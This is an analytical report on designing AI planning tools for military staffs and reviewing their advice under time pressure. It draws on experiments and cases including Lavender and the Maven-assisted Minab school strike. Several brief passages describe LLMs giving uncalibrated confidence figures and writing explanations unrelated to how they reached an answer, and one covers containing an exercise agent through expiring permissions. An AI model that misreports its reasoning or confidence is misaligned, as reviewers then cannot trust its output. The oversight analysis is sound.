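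Even a small drop in users' accuracy on good advice matters when the tool is usually right. Suppose that a planning tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time and that forcing has the same effects on its users. In 1,000 decisions, forcing would produce about 10 more right answers when the tool was wrong (50 × 0.19) and about 48 fewer when it was right (950 × 0.05). Forcing would be worth using only if following wrong advice did about five times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That is probably true of a river crossing under fire, but not of a routine request for vehicle parts.

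The trauma experiment shows the same trade-off. Recommendations appeared only at the end of each case, when most clinicians had already chosen an answer. Clinicians who had the right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared changed their answer only 2 times out of 31 (6 per cent). But those who had the wrong answer when a right recommendation appeared changed theirs only 15 times out of 66 (23 per cent). Already having an answer seems to have protected clinicians from bad advice, but also stopped most of them from using good advice. In about a third of the decisions due to receive a recommendation, clinicians had moved on before it appeared.

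Users also tend to dislike being forced to think. In the meal experiment, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than people who don't, though the latter may need the help more.

Showing advice only on request may do little by itself. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments was also optional, and most people who opened it still followed its wrong answers. An officer who opens a planning tool to save time will click "show advice" right away. Asking officers for their own answer first is harder to evade, though they can still enter a careless one. Officers won't draft a whole operation order just to see the tool's advice, so this works best with a question they can answer carefully in a minute or two, such as which of three routes looks best and why.

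### Confidence figures

In principle, a confidence figure shows people where to look. A hurried reviewer should read a plan with a 60 per cent confidence rating before one with 95 per cent. The meal experiment tested a version of this by showing the simulated AI's confidence as a percentage next to the explanation when the AI was uncertain. Participants did no better with the figure than with the explanation alone.

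A confidence figure is well calibrated if, for example, 90 per cent of the plans marked "90 per cent" turn out to be sound. Testers can check this by grouping plans by their stated confidence and counting the sound ones in each group. If only 28 of 40 plans marked "90 per cent" are sound, the figure is 20 points too high. An LLM can write "I am 94 per cent confident" whether or not the figure is well calibrated, so users should not treat it as a measurement before this test.

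Showing staff badly calibrated confidence scores can be worse than showing them none. Suppose that 20 of 100 plans are faulty and the staff have time to check 30. If they choose the 30 at random, they will read about 6 of the faulty plans. If they choose the 30 with the lowest scores, they might read 15 if the scores are good, but only 3 if the tool gives its highest scores to plans for an unfamiliar kind of problem that it handles badly. In that case, the staff would do worse than if they had chosen at random, and would believe they had checked the riskiest plans.

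In the pathology experiment described earlier, Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates tended to rely less on the AI, while those who were more confident when using the AI relied on it more. Showing a high confidence figure for the AI's output might strengthen the second tendency, though the experiment didn't test this.

It is better to display a tool's record on similar tasks. A statement such as "Three of 60 road resupply plans had a serious fault in testing" gives a count that someone can look up. The count doesn't show whether a particular plan is faulty, and it isn't presented as if it did.

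### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

Designers often add explanations, hoping people will notice the AI's bad reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom examine each explanation, because this takes effort. They cite studies in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, and trusted it more.

LLMs make this problem worse because they can write a convincing case for nearly anything. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by LLM explanations, some of which were designed to persuade. People relied on the AI more when they had explanations, and much of the increase came on predictions that were wrong. The finding about wrong predictions comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. Accuracy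 didn't meaningfully change, even though the most persuasive explanations made people much slower.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests why explanations have reduced over-reliance in some experiments but not others. It argues that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task themselves. In most earlier experiments, the two were about equally hard, so people had little reason to check. The paper reports experimental evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance without any forcing when checking is much easier than doing the task.

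For a planner, a useful explanation is therefore one that shortens the check. Two paragraphs on why a route is "logistically sustainable" leave the officer to work out the fuel alone. The officer can check this line in seconds:

360 km there and back × 0.5 litres per km × 40 trucks = 7,200 litres; the depot holds 9,000

In an earlier example, a five-minute check was worth making only if a fault would waste more than about 333 minutes of work. If a line like this cut the check to 30 seconds and reviewers still caught the same share of faults, the threshold would fall to about 33 minutes.

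The arithmetic can be right even when the inputs are invented, so each figure needs a link to the record it came from. The program should also take the figures directly from those records and do the sum itself, because an LLM asked to explain a total may write a plausible calculation unrelated to how it reached that total. Explaining what is in a plan also won't reveal what is missing from it, such as recovery vehicles.

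### Arguments for and against each option

Tim Miller proposed a more radical change, which he calls evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The user decides which option to examine and asks the tool for the evidence for and against it. The tool can also help rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't necessarily recommend any. An officer examining a northern route, for example, might see that it is shorter and hidden from the enemy but depends on one bridge.

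Experiments disagree about whether the evaluative AI framework works. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that it made decisions more accurate and reduced reliance on the AI, compared with giving recommendations or explanations alone. It also slightly increased the rejection of good advice compared with recommendations. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reported no improvement in decisions. Everyone who received evidence from the AI took longer, and many participants engaged with it only superficially. The first study's team includes the framework's inventor, which is a reason to want more replications but not to dismiss the result. Neither experiment was about military planning.

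In a headquarters, this design has two further weaknesses. If the tool always lists three points for and three against, a bad plan will look as defensible as a good one. Assessing every option under the same headings, such as fuel, bridges, timing and enemy reaction, would help with this. The user also chooses what to examine, so a staff with a favourite course of action may ask only about that one. Showing all the options together would make this less likely.

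### A second AI as critic

Designers can take the same idea further by having a second AI argue against the plan. The closest evidence comes from the trauma clinicians, because an AI recommendation that conflicted with a clinician's decision worked as an objection to it. Mastrianni and colleagues compare this role to a "provocateur". One emergency physician said that disagreement was useful even when the AI was wrong, because it made them stop and think. A surgeon found the disagreement "discomfiting" and said it led to second-guessing. Twelve participants ignored the recommendations altogether.

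These recommendations concerned single patients, whereas an AI critic for planners would have to criticise a long plan. Such a critic has to be judged by how many faults it finds and how many sound plans it objects to. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 plans are faulty, and that the critic objects to 60 per cent of the faulty plans and 20 per cent of the sound ones. It will raise 30 justified objections and 190 unjustified ones. Staff may soon stop reading its objections if only about 14 per cent of them are right.

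This critic could still be useful. Officers who examined only the 220 plans with objections would see 60 per cent of the faulty plans while reading 22 per cent of the total. But 20 of the 780 plans without objections would also be faulty. If officers treat a lack of objections as approval, they will pass all 20, including some they would have caught without the critic.

An LLM critic whose prompt demands a weakness will supply one for every plan, so its objections don't help users identify the bad plans. Like an AI umpire, the critic should run on a different model from the one it judges, though an ordinary program is better for anything it can calculate. Every objection should name a fact and its source. A user can quickly check "Bridge 14 is rated at 40 tonnes and the recovery vehicle weighs 60", whereas "the plan may underestimate logistical friction" could be true of any plan.

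### Assumptions, data age and untested conditions

The experiment closest to reviewing a course of action used AI-written plans for office writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 participants to each review five plans and the drafts based on them. Two plans were sound, and the other three had planted faults: one had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step and one contained irrelevant steps.

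Participants first rated whether the work was ready to use. One group then chose a step in the plan and identified the assumption behind it, either from a short list or in their own words. Another group picked the most critical step and described what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both tasks, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then gave a final rating and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked against the planted faults.

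The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest faults and the what-if group missed the most, and only the difference between these two groups was significant. The assumption group did not do significantly better than people who had no prompt, although the paper's abstract says that assumption prompts "most effectively reduced overreliance". The assumption prompts did not noticeably add to mental workload. Users thought the what-if questions were more helpful, even though the what-if group missed the most faults, which is another reason not to choose a design based on user preference.

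A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, the assumption prompts more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no prompt. But the order of the four groups is exactly the reverse of that in the simple figures, and the tasks with planted faults now have higher accuracy instead of lower. This pattern would appear if the statistical model had been predicting wrong answers rather than right ones. If so, the adjusted result would strongly favour the assumption prompts. Until Ghosh and colleagues clarify this, the prompts are worth trying but unproven.

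The case for showing the age of the data rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. A tool that took a depot's fuel stock from a 06:00 report will show the same figure at 17:00, even if two battalions have refuelled since. Printing "recorded 06:00, 11 hours ago" beside the figure takes up almost no space and shows the officer which number to confirm by radio. If every figure carries a time, officers will stop reading them, so the screen should highlight only figures older than a limit the staff set.

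Untested conditions need similar treatment. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists disclaimers and extra clicks among the ways to slow people down at critical moments. Users will learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears on every plan, and it doesn't help them tell one plan from another. If nobody has tested the tool in snow, a warning that appears only when the forecast shows snow on the route gives the officer a reason to treat that plan differently. Like the accreditation statement, the screen should never show the word "tested" without the conditions that the tests covered.

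### What time pressure changes

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether asking people for a first answer still works when they are in a hurry. In the main experiment, 316 online participants used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Half of them saw a timer that recommended 60 seconds per alien. One group had no AI, one saw its advice immediately, one saw it only after giving their own answer, and one got a random mixture.

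| | Followed poor advice | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no timer | 41% | 76 | 77% |
| Advice first, timer | 59% | 41 | 74% |
| Own answer first, no timer | 36% | 79 | 79% |
| Own answer first, timer | 44% | 55 | 76% |
| No AI, no timer | – | 86 | 66% |
| No AI, timer | – | 44 | 51% |

"Poor advice" includes recommendations of medicines that earned half marks because they worked but weren't the best available. The timer significantly increased the share of people who followed such advice when they saw it before answering. When they had to answer before seeing it, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. Under the timer, answering first added 14 seconds per puzzle, about a third, and did not significantly improve accuracy.

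In the bottom two rows, the timer lowered accuracy by 15 points for people without AI, but by only about 3 points for those with it. Hurried people relied on the AI more, and they also had more to gain from it.

Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing AI advice first gives the better balance of speed and accuracy under time pressure. That holds when there is a queue of equally important decisions. In 20 minutes, a person who sees the advice first could finish about 29 puzzles and earn about 22 marks, compared with 22 puzzles and 17 marks for a person who answers first. But the person who sees the advice first would also lose about 8 marks through mistakes, compared with about 5 for the other. A brigade staff with one plan to approve has no queue, so saving time is much less valuable, and a mistake may do far more harm than the loss of one mark.

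Answering before seeing the advice helped some people more than others. In an exploratory analysis, the half of participants who followed poor advice most often scored 55 per cent on hard, timed puzzles when the advice came first and 70 per cent when they answered first. The rest did about as well either way and were faster with the advice first. Each person's tendency to follow poor advice was fairly stable during the session, so a tool could in principle adapt to its user. In a headquarters, the software would then have to record which officers tend to follow poor advice, and commanders would need to decide who may see that record.

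In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people worked in alternating periods with and without a timer. The timer didn't significantly increase their reliance on advice shown first, but they kept working quickly after it was removed. Staff who always use a tool in rushed exercises may likewise get into the habit of reviewing plans quickly, even when they have plenty of time.

The evidence that time pressure increases reliance on AI advice is weaker than *Offloading Score* (2026) suggests. That study of programmers using AI tools calls the evidence for such an effect on tool reliance "robust", citing Swaroop and colleagues among others. The pathologists gave more weight to the AI under time pressure, but the average rose only from 0.48 to 0.54. Shaw and Nave's time-pressure experiment found no increase in how often people followed wrong answers.

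Whether users see the AI's answer before or after making their own decision may explain part of the disagreement. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with opposite results. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, participants saw an AI prediction at the start, and those with less time stayed closer to it when it was wrong. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, participants first made their own decision, and those with less time were less likely to switch to the AI's answer. In both, hurried people stayed closer to whatever came first. If this is right, a designer who expects users to be hurried should take the most care over what the screen shows first, and a rushed officer whose first answer is bad will be less likely to switch to a better one from the AI.

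Small additions to a display can lead people to decide too soon. In *Testing the effectiveness of icons for supporting distributed team decision making*, the only comparison here that used a simulated military task, people exchanged information with simulated teammates. An icon marking what they had sent helped keep information flowing, especially when time was short. An icon marking what they had received improved decisions only when there was little time pressure. As pressure rose, people with this icon increasingly decided before reading the most important message, perhaps because knowing it had arrived felt like enough. A green tick beside "fuel data received" could affect a logistics officer the same way.

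### One screen, before and after

This example redesigns an invented screen for the road resupply tool in the earlier sections. An officer has 15 minutes to choose among three courses of action (COAs) for supplying a brigade 180 kilometres away. The original screen opens with a green banner recommending COA 2 and hides the other two behind a tab. The redesigned screen opens with a map, the state of the bridges and the available fuel. The table gives the reason for each change.

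| Original screen | Redesigned screen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Recommended: COA 2" at the top | The officer marks a preferred route and its main risk, then sees the tool's preference | People with their own answer are harder to mislead |
| COAs 1 and 3 behind a tab | All three side by side, in an order unrelated to the tool's ranking | Officers can't compare a plan they haven't opened |
| "Confidence: 94%" | "3 of 60 road resupply plans had a serious fault in testing" | Nobody has checked the 94 per cent |
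| Two paragraphs praising COA 2 | The fuel calculation in one line, with links to the records | A short calculation is easier to check than an argument |
| "Expected losses: 3.4%" | "No loss estimate: tool untested under air attack" | The exact figure had no evidence behind it |
| "Data: current" | "Depot stock recorded 06:00, 11 hours ago" | The stock may have changed |
| "AI can make mistakes" on every plan | A warning only when a plan enters untested conditions, such as snow | A constant warning doesn't single out any plan |
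| Only the topics that the tool chose to cover | Fixed headings set by the staff, including "Vehicle recovery: none in plan" | A blank makes an omission visible |
| No objections | At most one objection per plan, with its source, from a separate program or model | A specific objection takes seconds to check |
| Large green "Approve" button | "Approve" and "Reject" in the same size and colour, after the officer picks the assumption most likely to fail | This directs attention to the plan's reasoning |

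Of these changes, asking for the officer's answer first has the best evidence behind it. The assumption question is supported by one ambiguous experiment, and the fixed headings are supported by argument alone. The headings are the only change that deals directly with omissions, but the screen can show that a heading is empty only if the staff have thought to include it.

Only two of the changes add a compulsory step. If marking a route takes two minutes and picking an assumption takes one, the two steps take up a fifth of a 15-minute review but more than half of a five-minute one. For a five-minute review, the designer should drop the assumption question and let the officer mark the route with a single click on the map. Most of the other changes should save time, since the officer no longer has to search for the bridge ratings or read two paragraphs of praise.

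A headquarters can compare the screens by planting faults, as in the trial described earlier. If officers accept 25 per cent of faulty plans with the original screen, detecting a drop to 15 per cent with the new one would take about 250 independent reviews of faulty plans with each screen. Testers should also count how many sound plans officers reject, since a screen full of warnings may scare them into rejecting plans whether or not they are faulty. If the new screen performs better, a second trial without the two compulsory steps would show whether they are worth the three minutes.

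## Review procedures when time is short

Even when a screen shows an officer the right figures, someone must still decide which plans get 15 minutes of review and which get one, who checks what, and what happens if time runs out. Armed forces can decide this by order. Kahn argues that they have unusual control over their users through doctrine, procedure and training, and so could become better than companies at managing the risks of AI. The evidence for individual procedures comes mostly from studies of online volunteers, students and clinicians. No published trial seems to have tested the whole sequence below on a military staff.

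### Sorting decisions before the crisis

A staff can't review everything thoroughly when time is short, so it should decide in advance which classes of decisions deserve the most review, based on whether anyone can undo them and how much harm a mistake would do. Agreeing on the classes takes an afternoon before a crisis, and the chief of staff then needs less than a minute to classify a decision during one.

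Suppose a team has an hour to review 20 recommendations, of which 14 are routine and easy to reverse, four are serious but reversible, and two are irreversible. Equal shares would give each recommendation three minutes. The team could instead divide the hour into one minute for each routine recommendation, four for each serious but reversible one, and 15 for each irreversible one. More mistakes will get through among the routine decisions, where the staff can correct them later.

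The case for sorting decisions by how easily they can be reversed rests on argument, and a decision's class can change. A brigade can turn round before it crosses a river, but perhaps not afterwards. A move that is easy to cancel can also provoke a response that is hard to reverse. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* cites NATO's 1983 exercise Able Archer, during which Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures. A later US intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise concealed preparations for a real attack. Any visible change in the readiness of nuclear forces therefore belongs in the highest class, even if an order to cancel it takes only a minute.

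### An estimate before anyone opens the tool

Next, one or two officers spend three minutes writing down the option they prefer, the resources it needs and the risk that worries them most. The tool stays closed until they finish. In the experiments, people who answered before seeing advice were better at resisting wrong advice but also made less use of right advice. Those experiments used short questions and tested people working alone.

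A numerical estimate is more useful here than an opinion because the staff can agree beforehand how large a gap between their figure and the tool's should worry them. If the logistics officer expects a convoy to need 7,000 litres of fuel and the tool plans for 3,000, somebody has to explain the difference before the plan proceeds. Either figure may be wrong, so the gap should trigger a check rather than a rejection. The threshold has to be larger than the officers' usual error. If their quick estimates are often 20 per cent out, a 10 per cent threshold will cause too many false alarms.

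The commander should speak last. Once a general has praised the northern route, a captain's estimate is no longer independent of the general's.

### Checking the assumptions that could sink the plan

With five minutes left for checking, an officer who starts at page one will probably spend them on page one. It is better to list what the plan takes for granted and pick the few assumptions that would ruin it if they were false. Suppose the staff make these guesses about a road convoy:

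| Assumption | Chance that it is false | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| The depot still has the fuel on record | 20% | 2 minutes |
| All the trucks are working | 10% | 2 minutes |
| The bridge will carry the heaviest vehicle | 5% | 1 minute |
| The enemy's reserve will stay where it is | 30% | Longer than the staff have |

If the first three assumptions are independent, about 32 per cent of such plans rest on at least one that is false (1 − 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95). Checking all three takes five minutes. If each check exposes a false assumption nine times in ten, only about 3 per cent of plans will still rest on one afterwards. The percentages are guesses, but checking the fuel by radio would be worthwhile even if they were far off.

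Nobody can find out in time whether the fourth assumption is true, so the plan needs a fallback in case it is false, such as a second route and a signal for the convoy to take it.

Each check must use a source the tool did not use, such as a call to the depot instead of the stock record the software read. Checking a few assumptions won't reveal what the plan leaves out, so reviewers should also spend a minute on the fixed headings described in the previous section. There is little direct evidence for this procedure. The closest experiment, by Ghosh and colleagues, used office tasks and gave ambiguous results.

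### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 60 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the share of faults caught rises from 40 to 64 per cent. If both rely on the same cue, such as the tool's green tick or a colleague's opinion, they miss the same faults and the figure stays at 60 per cent. For cases in between, the share that both miss is

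*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

where *m* is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ measures how strongly their misses go together, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical.

| How the reviewers work | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| Independent misses | 36% |
| Separate reviews, but half the faults are invisible to both | 52% |
| Both follow the same cue | 60% |
| Each catches only faults that the other misses | 20% |

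The second row is probably nearer to real life than the first, because two people with the same training will tend to find the same faults hard. In that row, each reviewer misses 20 per cent of the easy faults and all of the hard ones, which still averages 60 per cent. Together they miss 4 per cent of the easy faults and all of the hard ones, or 52 per cent overall, even though they do not confer. The last row shows the benefit of giving them different work, for example by asking one to check supplies and the other movement.

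The value of a second reviewer depends on how the staff combines the two verdicts. If each reviewer independently catches 40 per cent of faulty plans, stopping a plan on any objection stops 64 per cent of the faulty ones. Requiring both to object stops only 16 per cent, far fewer than one reviewer would stop alone. But if each reviewer also objects to 10 per cent of sound plans, acting on any objection would hold up 19 per cent of those. An objection should therefore lead to a two-minute check of the disputed fact, and the staff can proceed if the plan passes.

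There is some evidence that adding a second person doesn't by itself reduce automation bias. In a simulated-flight experiment published in 2000 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues, two-person crews missed events and followed wrong automated directions as often as people working alone. The crews worked together, so the experiment didn't test separate reviews, but the result is still a good reason to have reviewers write their verdicts before they confer. If both reviewers read at the same time, the second adds only the two minutes needed to compare notes, though the staff must find another officer.

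### Objections, reasons and defaults

A named officer should argue against the plan for about two minutes. Assigning the role protects a junior officer who would otherwise risk looking obstructive. However, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found in experiments with small groups that sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking than people playing devil's advocate. If an officer already doubts the plan, that officer should have the job. Otherwise the staff should rotate it, since people soon discount a colleague who objects every day. Like an AI critic, the objector should name one fact that would make the plan fail and say how to check it.

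Whoever approves a plan should then write one sentence explaining why, which takes a minute. If officers must give a reason only when they reject the tool's advice, approving takes less work than rejecting. The sentence should record what the officer checked, such as "Depot confirmed 6,500 litres by radio at 14:09". In another of Skitka and Mosier's experiments, people who had to account for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer automation errors than people who did not. Those participants expected someone to question them. If nobody reads the explanations, officers will probably just write "reviewed and approved".

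Finally, the staff need to know what happens if time runs out. People often assume that the safe default is to wait, but waiting can also kill. Let *p* be the chance that the plan is faulty, *k* the loss from carrying out a faulty plan and *w* the loss from holding back a sound one. Acting on the plan is the better default when

*p* < *w* / (*w* + *k*)

With *w* = 1 and *k* = 10, the limit is about 9 per cent. In the running example, 5 per cent of the tool's resupply plans were wrong, so those plans should go ahead. Its river-crossing plans should wait, because 17 of 40 (42.5 per cent) were faulty. If the brigade is under artillery fire and *w* rises to 20, the limit becomes 67 per cent and the crossing plan should go ahead too. The staff should do these sums beforehand, because they are very hard to do at three in the morning.

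A default also gives people a way to avoid responsibility, since an officer who lets the deadline pass has not signed anything. Recording who set the default and how often the staff use it would discourage this.

### A 20-minute decision

In a hypothetical case, 40 trucks must leave a depot at 14:20 to reach a brigade before dark. At 14:00 an engineer reports that the enemy has destroyed the bridge on the planned route. The planning tool can propose other routes in seconds.

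| Minutes | What the staff do |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | The chief of staff names the class (serious, but reversible while the trucks can turn round) and the default (hold the convoy for an hour) |
| 1–4 | The logistics officer and the engineer separately write down a route, the fuel it needs and its main risk |
| 4–5 | An operator enters the standard request, and the tool proposes three routes |
| 5–7 | The staff compare these with the two estimates and choose three assumptions to check |
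| 7–12 | The logistics officer radios the depot, the engineer asks about the remaining bridges, and the intelligence officer looks for the latest report on the road |
| 12–14 | The logistics officer and the engineer each write a verdict without talking |
| 14–16 | They compare verdicts, and the operations officer argues against the leading route |
| 16–18 | The commander asks questions and decides |
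| 18–19 | The commander writes one sentence giving the reason |
| 19–20 | The staff send the order |

Suppose the tool recommends a 360-kilometre round trip that needs 7,200 litres of fuel. The stock record shows 9,000 litres, but depot staff reply that they now have 6,500. A shorter round trip of 300 kilometres needs 6,000. The operations officer objects that 500 litres is too small a margin if the trucks have to wait at a checkpoint. The commander chooses the shorter route anyway and asks the brigade to send a fuel tanker to meet the convoy. The whole staff could have read the plan twice without finding the shortage, because the plan agreed with the stock record.

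The full procedure occupies a commander, a chief of staff and four other officers for 20 minutes per convoy, so they can review at most three convoys an hour. A staff with only five minutes could spend half a minute naming the class and the default, one minute making an estimate, two checking the most doubtful assumption, one deciding and half a minute writing down the reason. This shorter version drops the second reviewer and the objector, so it suits decisions that the staff can still reverse. Trials with planted faults, like those described earlier, would show whether the full procedure catches enough extra faults to be worth the additional time.

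### The dispute about Lavender

Accounts of real operations seldom include how long reviews took. The best-known claim concerns Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military said its analysts had to examine targets independently.

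Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. They cite a 2024 article by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the *Washington Post* and say the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required under Israel's rules of engagement. They don't investigate the controversy fully, calling it beyond the scope of their paper. Outsiders can't settle the matter without records of review times and of how often reviewers overruled the system.

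The two accounts call for different remedies. If reviewers had only seconds, they needed more time and a source other than Lavender. If commanders accepted weak identifications, a slower review under the same rules might have approved many of the same people. To use invented numbers, a strict threshold might mark 100 people, 5 of them wrongly, and a loose one 400, 60 of them wrongly. Reviewers who catch half the errors would miss two or three under the strict threshold and 30 under the loose one. In this example, the officer who sets the threshold has more influence over the result than any reviewer.

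### Maven and the Minab school strike

The United States made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir, in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said it helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Kahn and colleagues report that in an earlier Army trial, 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. US policy still required humans to select every target (Defense One, 2026).

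On the first day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts exceed 170.

Early reports did not establish that Maven had nominated the school. According to a *Washington Post* report relayed by Gupta, a former senior defence official warned against assuming it had, because the site had probably been on US target lists for years. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted sources who blamed people.

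The fullest account came in September, when unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that an intelligence database still listed the school site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The site was entered into Maven under that label with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. On this account, the error predated the software's role in the war. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

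The officials also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale information. It isn't clear why they expected this. If the account is right, their mistake was an omission error. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for the data, but said users often come to understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies.

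Many people could have stopped the strike. A US target traditionally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. But reviewers who all start from the same database entry share a cue, and the two-reviewer calculation applies however many of them there are. One analyst had independently noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

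Reviewers who specialise in civilian harm might have started from different evidence. Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. The U.S. Senate's *letter to secretary hegseth on civilian harm war in iran* (2026) also describes this cut. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

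Speed also contributed. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Satellite pictures contained the evidence needed to check the assumption that the site was still military. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. If comparing the date of a target's classification with recent images takes five minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes about 83 hours of work, or just over eight hours for ten people. Planners can fit that into a campaign prepared in advance, though five minutes is a guess and some sites would need longer. The check would have to cover every target, because nobody knew beforehand which entry was out of date.

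The latest published official findings come from the UN fact-finding mission on Iran, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports the mission's conclusion that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The mission also found that US forces had failed to verify the target adequately and had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the Pentagon officials described an outdated classification, and both accounts could be true. The report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it.

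The Pentagon has not published its own findings. It opened an inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6, led by a general from outside the chain of command of those involved, according to Lawfare. Officials said in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. The UnPopulist's *The Pentagon Under the ‘Most Transparent’ Administration Is Sitting on Its Report* (2026) cites press reports that senior officials meant to withhold it until after the November elections. On 22 November, a report by the Russian regional outlet 72news.ru, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), still described the causes of the strike as undisclosed. Until the Pentagon publishes, the available accounts of Maven's part in the strike come from unnamed officials and from a company with a commercial interest in the answer.

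### Exercise data mistaken for real events

A staff can also carefully review a plan for responding to an event that never happened. On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario was mistakenly sent outside the headquarters of NORAD, the US-Canadian air-defence command, and American air-defence aircraft took off. According to a US diplomatic account from the time, checks showed in less than six minutes that the warning was false, and commanders recalled the aircraft. None of them carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status.

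Two of the principles above limited the damage. Warning satellites and radars, which did not depend on the recording, showed no attack, and commanders could reverse the first response.

AI tools create new ways for material to lose its exercise label. An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical chain in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. If the label drops out, an officer sees three documents that agree, all derived from one invented event. The article is one analyst's argument, and it cites no case of AI causing exercise material to be mistaken for real. It says no such case was reported at either of two events in October 2026, a US Army planning experiment with AI tools and the NATO exercise STEADFAST DUEL.

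The article proposes provenance labels that stay attached to data through every summary, export and exchange between national systems. For a fictional strike, the label might read "Exercise event, invented by the control staff, not for operational use". Software should not treat a report as verified if the report has lost its record of origin. Officers can also mistake a real event for an exercise. On 11 September 2001, when air-defence staff in the north-eastern United States heard of a hijacking, they first asked whether it was part of an exercise. A missing label should therefore mean "origin unknown", and the reviewer should ask which sensor or person saw the event. This takes less than a minute if the reviewer can reach the sensor's operators by phone.

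Expiring permissions limit what an AI agent can do. An agent in an exercise might have permission to message one real logistics unit until 18:00 on Friday, for a stated purpose and on a named officer's authority. After that, the unit's system rejects its messages, regardless of the agent's instructions. Using the agent in real operations would require a separate human decision. Writing "exercise only" in a prompt is much weaker protection because it relies on the model to follow the instruction.

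Exercise directors can test both controls by removing a label, replaying an old briefing or sending a simulated order towards a real unit's system. They would record what was blocked, what reached a person, and whether other software kept running after the first agent stopped. The controls need not make exercises slow or artificial, because most of the checks run in software and the enemy in the scenario can be as unpredictable as before.

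## Crew training, command rules and monitoring in service

Review procedures work only if officers know how their tool fails and can plan without it. Air-defence crews have supervised automated weapons since the 1980s, so they provide the longest record of what happens when operators lack that knowledge and skill. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis can track aircraft and missiles, classify each as hostile or not, and fire without a human order. A planning staff usually has more time than an air-defence crew, but both must decide when to overrule software that is nearly always right.

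### How the Army and Navy ran similar systems

Kahn and colleagues compare the two because the systems work in much the same way, while the services managed them very differently.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating modes | Semi-automatic: an operator must authorise each shot. Automatic: the system fires unless an operator stops it | Separate rules for identifying tracks, removing false ones, warning the crew and firing, which the crew can switch on one by one |
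| Usual practice | Army guidance in 2002 made automatic the default | Several sailors work on identifying each track, and can do so by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Set drills, and trust in the system | Manuals warn that equipment may fail |
| Authority to fire | The battery in self-defence, otherwise the air commander | The ship's captain |

The contrast in training is less certain than the table suggests. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after an Aegis ship shot down an airliner, so it may reflect what the Navy learned from that disaster.

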